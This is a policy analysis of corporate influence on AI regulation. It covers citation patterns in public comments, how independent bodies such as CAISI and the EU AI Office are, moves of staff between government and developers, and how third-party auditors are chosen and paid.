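| Commenter | Multiplier for all citations | Expected citations at typical length | Research articles, relative to business | Legal sources, relative to business |
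|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade groups and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 | About 8 | 1.2 |

Several of these differences are too uncertain to rely on. For example, the data don't show whether trade groups and businesses differ in how many research articles they cite, or whether universities and businesses differ in how many legal sources they cite. Overall, though, comments from every other kind of organization clearly carried more citations than business comments of the same length.

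The comparison is between comments of the same length, which matters because the exponent of 1.26 means that a comment twice as long carries about 2.4 times as many citations (2^1.26 ≈ 2.4). A business comment of twice the typical length would have about 9.6 citations, slightly more than a civil society comment of typical length. If businesses wrote much longer comments than everyone else, they could still submit the most material in total, which was Wagner's worry.

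Tran and colleagues counted trade associations separately from businesses, although associations often speak for companies. Associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. The researchers suggest that companies describe their own experience while their associations make the legal case. A combined figure would fall between the two, so the gap between industry as a whole and the other groups is smaller than the gap between businesses alone and those groups.

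The team also counted self-citations, meaning citations to work by the commenter's own organization. Earlier research had found that food companies cited themselves more than other commenters did in public health consultations, but the team did not find this pattern among AI companies. About 56 percent of the 779 organizations cited themselves at least once, and the differences between groups were too small to be reliable. Thirty-eight organizations made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 54.8 percent. These were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups or coalitions.

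Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture, in which companies gain control of the process by overwhelming agencies with technical material. They did not find that business comments contained more formal evidence than others or relied more on the company's own research, as would be expected if companies were capturing agencies this way.

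This is good evidence against one particular mechanism, but citations measure only the evidence that a commenter documents. A company's information advantage lies mostly in things it hasn't published, so it often has nothing to cite. If a company writes that its engineers would need 60 days to complete a safety test, the agency learns something it probably can't check, and the citation count is still zero. SIIA's 2024 objections to BIS's questions about pausing development were probably of this kind.

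Tran and colleagues also see a contradiction between companies' calls for "evidence-based" policy and the thin citations the companies offer themselves. The contrast is awkward for the companies, but the two are compatible if a company believes that only those who propose a new rule have to prove their case.

The researchers couldn't test whether any of this evidence changed policy, because many of the proposals never led to a regulation. They also didn't examine how commenters used the sources they cited, so a comment that cites nine papers selectively would score higher than one that describes a single relevant study fairly.

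### Who answers when governments ask

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) examines a much larger set of comments, the 10,068 published responses to the White House's February 2025 request for public input on its AI Action Plan. The researchers read 45 closely and used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort the full set by type of sender and attitude to AI. They discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague. Of the remaining 9,583 responses, 16 came from companies they classed as Big Tech, 249 from smaller technology companies and investors, and 9,318 from what they called civil society.

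The civil society category is so broad that it is hard to use. It includes individuals, universities and campaign groups, but also local governments, JPMorgan Chase and every trade association, so a letter from an association of AI companies would count as civil society. The overall totals therefore can't show whether industry and the public disagreed, and the close reading of 45 responses is more informative.

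In that smaller set, the companies mostly wanted light regulation but differed on the details. OpenAI, Google and Meta all warned about differing state laws, and OpenAI and Google asked for federal preemption. IBM and Microsoft preferred rules that vary with the risk of each use, and IBM wanted assessments to stay voluntary. Meta opposed export controls on open model weights. Anthropic, the exception among the large developers, wanted required tests for dangerous capabilities if there was evidence of national security risks, and it asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute. Some of these requests contradict each other, so it is hard to say whether the industry as a whole got what it wanted.

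How the model sorted comments by attitude depended partly on the researchers' instructions. They told it to label a commenter a "National Security Hawk" if the comment emphasized American leadership in a global competition. Companies know this argument appeals to the White House, so the label may reflect their tactics as much as their views. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of sender about 99 percent of the time and on attitude about 85 percent of the time.

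(Google and OpenAI had both submitted comments themselves. There is no sign that this affected the sorting, but similar worries will become more serious as agencies use language models to analyze comments, which at least seven already do. When *DOCKET*'s researchers asked models to respond to proposed rules, most agreed more with government and industry commenters than with labor unions. Writing a response is a different task from summarizing other people's, so this is only a reason to check.)

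Consultations in other countries attracted far fewer people. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared a US request for comment on models with openly available weights (326 comments), an Australian discussion paper on responsible AI (510) and a Colombian plan for ethical AI adoption (73). They examined how each government publicized the consultation, what background it provided, who responded and whether there was evidence that officials used the comments.

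Companies sent a minority of the submissions in each consultation. Individuals sent 74 percent of the American comments, while companies and trade associations together sent 12 percent. In Australia, businesses sent about 30 percent of the published submissions. In Colombia, academics sent more than half of the comments and the private sector about a quarter.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that officials in all three countries were not really listening to the public. They make a good case that none of the governments did much to reach people outside the usual policy circles or to show how it used their comments. Their complaint that less than 1 percent of the population took part is weaker, since 1 percent of Americans is more than three million people, and no agency could read that many comments on model weights. Their conclusion also doesn't imply that officials listened to companies instead,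 because officials may have ignored companies too.

The Australian case shows one limit of studying written comments. The government also held a virtual town hall and eleven roundtables, three of them with ministers. About 550 people attended these events, more than the number who sent submissions, but the government did not release their names, so researchers cannot tell who spoke to ministers.

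### Comparing requests with outcomes

The Action Plan came out in July 2025, a month after Carvão and colleagues finished their paper. According to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, the plan emphasized innovation, infrastructure and international security, and continued to support evaluations. IBM's chief executive praised its support for open innovation, which IBM had asked for in its comment, and Meta welcomed the changes that favored investment. Fortune (2025) reported that 95 groups signed a resolution against industry-driven AI policy the day before the release, and that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute predicted the plan would come "straight from Big Tech's mouth".

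The plan matched what companies had requested, but this is weak evidence that they influenced it. The White House had asked for comments under an order that already called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so it would probably have written a plan that most technology companies liked even if none of them had replied. Requests that went against the administration's general approach are better evidence. For example, Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, and it did, but security officials and many other companies wanted that too.

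Researchers outside AI have compared requests and results more systematically. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. They selected 36 rulemakings and about 70,000 comments from 6,145 dockets. They split each rule into separate obligations, such as a deadline, an exemption or a reporting duty, and checked which ones commenters had discussed and which the agency had changed.

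Rules that attracted more comment also changed more. Within a single rule, however, neither the amount of comment on an obligation nor the type of commenter was clearly associated with how it changed. This is probably because controversial rules attract both comments and revisions, without one necessarily causing the other. Most changes were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

This last finding has two possible explanations. Agency staff may have rethought their own proposal, in which case outside influence of any kind matters less than people assume. Or someone may have asked for the changes during meetings or White House reviews, which studies of comments miss. We can't tell which from the EPA data, and the same uncertainty applies to the late changes to SB 53.

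*DOCKET* covers 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026. When agencies answered comments, they agreed with 25 percent, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. That is fairly responsive, although agencies may be selective about which comments they answer. But the study's figures on borrowed wording leave another gap, because they cover only provisions that agencies added or modified. In rules with both a proposed and a final text, agencies dropped about 70,000 provisions and modified only about 12,000, though some apparent deletions may be provisions that the software failed to match. Even so, regulated companies often want deletion most, and a deleted provision, such as California's audit requirement, contains no wording to trace.

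### How both results can be true

The disagreement between the studies is smallest on the one mechanism that they both covered. Tran and colleagues tested whether companies overload agencies with evidence and found no sign of it. Wei's table of channels included information overload as well, and experts in only one of the 17 interviews discussed it. The experts were far more worried about companies withholding information. If companies do that, their comments should contain little evidence, which is what Tran and colleagues found. (This doesn't prove that companies withhold anything. A company that simply didn't care about a docket would also cite very little.)

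Companies may also put less work into comments because they have better ways to reach officials. A large developer can brief officials in person, as model providers did in their own workshops on the European Code of Practice, and treat the comment as a formality, while a professor without a lobbyist has to put the whole argument in the letter. If so, weak business comments are a sign of good access. Lobbying and meeting records give this explanation some support, since they show that industry spent much more than civil society and had many more meetings.

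A skeptic would reply that the interviews and news stories make industry influence look wider than it is. The interviewers showed experts a list of ways industry might have influence, and interviewed nobody then working for a developer. The news coders searched for stories with company names in the headlines. Neither team did the same for other groups, and Wei and colleagues say they left out influence by other interests. If asked about universities and AI safety groups, experts might have named agenda-setting, advocacy and media work for them too. The expert report behind SB 53 is a clear example of academics setting an agenda. Evidence that companies use a channel doesn't show that they have an advantage in it.

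The skeptic is right about what these studies prove, but industry's advantage in access is well documented elsewhere. Industry does not seem to have an advantage in published evidence. It is still unknown how much its access achieves.

A better study would collect requests from every group before a new draft appears, then have coders who don't know who made each request judge whether the draft granted it. It would also need to grade requests by how large a change they seek. Suppose companies make 40 requests to clarify wording and ten to change policy, while safety groups make ten and 40. If officials grant both groups half of their clarifications and a tenth of their policy changes, companies get 21 of their 50 requests and safety groups get nine. Companies would look more than twice as influential even though officials treated both groups alike.

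The European Code of Practice would be a good subject for such a study because many different groups commented on its several drafts. But some of the most important requests are known only from leaked papers, so researchers would first need the Commission to release the rest.

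## How independent the overseeing bodies are

Companies' better access to officials would matter less if the bodies that apply the rules could safely make decisions that companies dislike. Political scientists judge a regulator's independence partly by its legal protections and partly by what happens in practice, including where its staff work before and after their time there. The bodies that oversee frontier AI have few legal protections, and most of them rely on developers for much of what they know.

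### Measuring independence

Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, measured the formal independence of European regulators with 21 questions about the laws behind them. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1. An agency head with a term of more than eight years scores 1, for instance, and one with no fixed term scores 0. The questions fall into five groups, and the index is the average of the five group averages:

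independence = (head + board + relations with government and parliament + finances and organization + regulatory powers) ÷ 5

An agency with group averages of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.75 and 0.25 would score 0.5. Italy's electricity regulator scored 0.75 and Britain's Financial Services Authority 0.56. The score was 0 where a ministry regulated an industry directly.

Six questions deal with the agency's head, so each is worth a thirtieth of the total, but the only question on regulatory powers is worth a fifth. Giving an agency sole control of its sector therefore adds six times as much to its score as making its head impossible to dismiss, even though an agency with wide powers can still take orders from a minister. *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* notes that other indices also give higher independence scores to agencies with more powers.

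The index measures independence from politicians, which is a bigger limitation for anyone studying capture. An agency funded by fees from the companies it regulates scores higher than one funded by the government. That makes sense if the danger is a minister cutting an agency's budget in retaliation, but not if the danger is influence from the companies.

Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, add tests of independence from politicians and industry in practice, including how often people move between the agency and the companies, how often the two are in contact, whether the agency's budget is adequate, and how much outsiders influence its decisions. Among 16 European regulators, formal independence explained only 5 percent of the variation in actual independence from politicians. With so few agencies, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a strong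 link, and Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, found from data on chief executives' appointments that formal independence did matter. Legal protections are probably worth getting right, but they don't by themselves determine whether a regulator is independent in practice.

### Five overseeing bodies compared

New York's office is the closest the United States has to a conventional AI regulator. It reports to the state's superintendent of financial services and can write rules, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It will also run two reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's Office of Emergency Services, by contrast, mostly deals with disasters such as earthquakes and fires.

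| Body | Who controls its leadership | Source of money | Powers | Main reliance on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Commerce Department | Federal budget, $10 million a year | Tests models by agreement | Consent to every test |
| EU AI Office | European Commission, which it is part of | EU budget | Can demand access to models; the Commission can fine developers and restrict sales | Developers' own risk assessments |
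| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National budget, about $80 million a year | Tests models by agreement | Consent to every test |
| New York's new office | Superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints | Fees on large developers | Writes rules and receives reports; the attorney general seeks fines | Developers' documents and incident reports |
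| California's Office of Emergency Services | Governor | State budget | Receives reports; the attorney general seeks fines | Developers' documents and incident reports |

None of these bodies would score high on Gilardi's index. The EU AI Office is part of the Commission, so it might score little better than a ministry, even though it has the strongest powers over developers. It is open to political pressure because a Commission that fears American tariffs can tell its own department to go slowly, which would be harder with a separate agency.

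New York's office would gain points for its funding. Developers fund it through compulsory fees, which limits the risk of capture because a company can't withhold its share when the office annoys it. The more serious worry is that the office has no record yet. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) predicts close scrutiny because the Department of Financial Services has enforced its cybersecurity rules aggressively. But those rules cover banks and insurers, whose business the department already understood.

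The British institute has about eight times CAISI's budget but no more legal power to demand a test. Its early leaders included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Hiring from developers gave it expertise that a ministry would have struggled to find elsewhere, but it also meant that staff were testing models built by their friends and former colleagues.

### CAISI and its changing brief

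The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI on June 3, 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The Biden-era institute had aimed to study risks to public safety and individual rights as well as national security. CAISI's brief focused on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

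Much of the institute's work continued. CAISI kept the power to make voluntary testing agreements, run unclassified evaluations and help write voluntary standards. A group of agencies that tests models for national security risks also survived the change and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, published by CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in his organization's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His organization had campaigned for the institute, but CAISI's list of duties mostly supports his claim.

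The brief also gave CAISI duties that fit badly with testing. CAISI is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) put the spread and adoption of AI first among CAISI's focus areas. An official who finds a serious flaw in an American model may therefore work for the same small office that promotes American models abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it, and Congress split the agency up in 1974 largely for that reason.

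No statute establishes CAISI, so the Commerce Department can reorganize it without asking Congress. By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The brief in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

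CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is small compared with what it oversees. At their recent rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spend about three times as much on federal lobbying. If an expert costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 experts and leave nothing for computing. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

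### Who has been controlling CAISI?

CAISI's leadership was unusually unstable in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still joining. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks, but the post was still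 vacant in November.

The White House had also limited what CAISI could publish. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported the restrictions and linked them to growing national security concerns. Later that month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to ask the administration to let CAISI keep publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open results help American researchers and that CAISI's reports had exposed security flaws in models from China's DeepSeek. Publication may not have stopped entirely at first, because NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's report.

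By November, officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press, which wrote the story, that CAISI's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money.

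These events are much better evidence of White House control than of company control. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which a company trying to weaken it would be unlikely to do in public. The reported reason for removing Burns more likely reflects the administration's dispute with Anthropic than a general objection to people from industry, since the same White House had employed David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both from venture capital.

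Political control can still benefit companies. Gilardi and Maggetti argue that an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters", so one that is weakly independent of politicians should be strongly independent of the industry. That holds when politicians and the industry want different things, but if a president and a developer both wanted a worrying test result kept quiet, CAISI's staff would have nobody to turn to.

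A developer can also refuse a test, or agree to one and share less than the testers need. Developers have been less free to refuse since June 2026, because they now have to consider export controls and other retaliation. This gives CAISI more access than its legal position alone would. But the pressure comes from the White House, which could use it for other purposes or stop applying it.

### Moves between government and industry

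Dean Ball's career is a prominent example of the revolving door between government and industry. Ball co-wrote Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan and started at OpenAI on July 6, 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). He spent most of the year in between at that think tank. His team at OpenAI works on proposals for legislation and the company's internal governance, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes him as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government.

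Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, has joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He is still a senior technical adviser at CAISI. The foundation says he will recuse himself at CAISI from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This addresses the most obvious conflict, but it also removes one of the government's leading experts from model evaluation, which is CAISI's main work. It is unclear whether the recusal covers general testing standards, which would affect OpenAI along with every other developer.

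Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that David Sacks left his White House post for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and that Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. Trump has since asked the council for a report on AI risks, so Sacks, a technology investor, may help write it. Anthropic has in turn added a policy official from Trump's first term to its board, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* reports.

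These moves show that companies value people who know how the government works, but not that anyone did a future employer a favor. Ball, for example, was already arguing against compute thresholds and for private oversight before he worked in the White House. Connecting his policy work to his later job would require evidence such as a change of position after OpenAI approached him.

Studies of other industries give mixed evidence on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes regulators more lenient. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers who left the securities regulator for private practice had generally been tougher, probably because tough cases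 demonstrated their skill. Thatcher's *Regulation after delegation* found that senior regulators' careers in Europe were fairly separate from the businesses they regulated. Frontier AI may be more like the patent office, because a few companies do most of the hiring and evaluators can easily guess who might employ them next.

Companies can also reach officials without hiring them. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit linked to a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the aides met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The guests included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI and aides to two leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force. Four days after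 they returned, Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act.

The timing is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the draft was 269 pages long and its sponsors must have written most of it before the trip. The draft also provided for outside safety audits twice a year, though the trade association liked its limits on state laws. The trip is better evidence of unequal access, since an advocacy group with a few staff could not easily spend three days with the same aides and pay for their flights.

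### Who chooses and pays the auditors?

Outside auditors could make up for some of what public bodies lack, but their independence depends heavily on who hires them. Under Illinois's SB 315, each large developer will choose and pay its own auditor and can look for another the following year. Rep. Jay Obernolte's announcement of the federal FRONTIER Act does not specify who would select or pay the auditors. The companies in the White House accord are choosing their own auditors.

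Two developers have gone further by letting evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that it had given six staff members of the nonprofit METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. The following month, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in "Our first phase of embedded assessments". Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

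These terms are better than an audit that a company can suppress. A request for delay is weaker than a veto, but an evaluator who hopes to return next year has some reason to grant it. Delay also matters more in AI than in most industries. If a developer releases a model in October and the evaluator withholds a critical report for three months, customers will have been using the model throughout, and its successor may be nearly ready.

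Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Bank examiners have a legal right to be there, whereas METR depends on an agreement with the company. Even a legal right doesn't guarantee independence, because working inside a company for months can make its way of thinking seem normal, even to someone it doesn't pay. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York led by David Beim, a finance professor, found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks.

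### The case for private oversight

Ball's framework for private governance would make outside checking voluntary. The government would authorize several private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Developers that did not take part would remain subject to ordinary law.

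Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that nobody yet knows which approach works best. Competing bodies could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly. The troubles at CAISI strengthen his case in one respect, because the White House can silence one small office with an instruction but would find it harder to silence several private organizations.

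The certifiers would compete for business from the companies they judge. Suppose one body rejects a fifth of applicants and another rejects a twentieth, and both certificates give the same legal protection. Developers would have good reason to choose the easier one, and the stricter body would lose business until it relaxed its standards. Ball anticipates this race to the bottom and includes safeguards, with the government overseeing the private bodies. But the government would need officials who could recognize a lax certificate, and the shortage of such officials is part of the reason for turning to private bodies.

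Company-paid audits can be useful. Investors rely on them for corporate accounts, although Congress created a board to inspect the auditors and barred them from selling most consulting services to the same clients only after the Enron scandal. Accountants also had decades of agreed standards to work from. AI auditors have few, so an auditor who wants to please a client can do so without breaking any clear rule. California's SB 813, under which the state will approve private verifiers, may show whether a government can set useful criteria this early.

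### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Wei and colleagues, who interviewed policy experts about corporate influence, recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding and stricter rules on transparency and ethics. The best evidence concerns how auditors get paid.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a change to pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution when the true figure was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. They later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less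 likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the funding alone. A chimney is also easier to recheck than a company's safety practices. Still, Illinois could copy the main features by collecting the audit fee itself and assigning the auditor, and New York already has a way to charge large developers. But few organizations are qualified to audit a frontier developer. If only four exist and two work for the company in other roles, random assignment can only choose between the remaining two.

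More public expertise would help with almost every other problem, including judging whether an auditor did its job. The main obstacle to building it in Washington is money. But without a right of access, even expert testers depend on companies' consent, as Britain's better-funded institute still does. A large, independent staff doesn't guarantee effective oversight either. Gilardi and Maggetti point out that Britain's Financial Services Authority had more than 2,500 employees and was independent both on paper and in practice, yet failed to prevent the financial crisis. They also report that European regulators active in international networks tended to be more independent of industry, because colleagues abroad gave them another source of information. CAISI and its foreign counterparts could inform each other in the same way if governments allowed them to share results.

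Disclosing contacts takes little effort and would mostly help people outside government. But a list of meetings alone, like Europe's, would leave out what companies asked for. A better rule would require officials to publish each draft with companies' written requests about it, after a short delay to protect security information. California's legislature could have settled much of the argument about SB 53 this way.

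Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before working for a company they dealt with, look less promising. US law already restricts some senior officials from lobbying their former departments for a year or more, but it generally lets them work for companies they dealt with. A one-year ban on employment would have delayed Ball's start at OpenAI by only a few weeks. A much longer ban might keep good researchers out of government, since their skills quickly become outdated and the companies pay far more. A narrower rule would bar evaluators from negotiating a job with a developer while testing its models, and require them to report any job offer.
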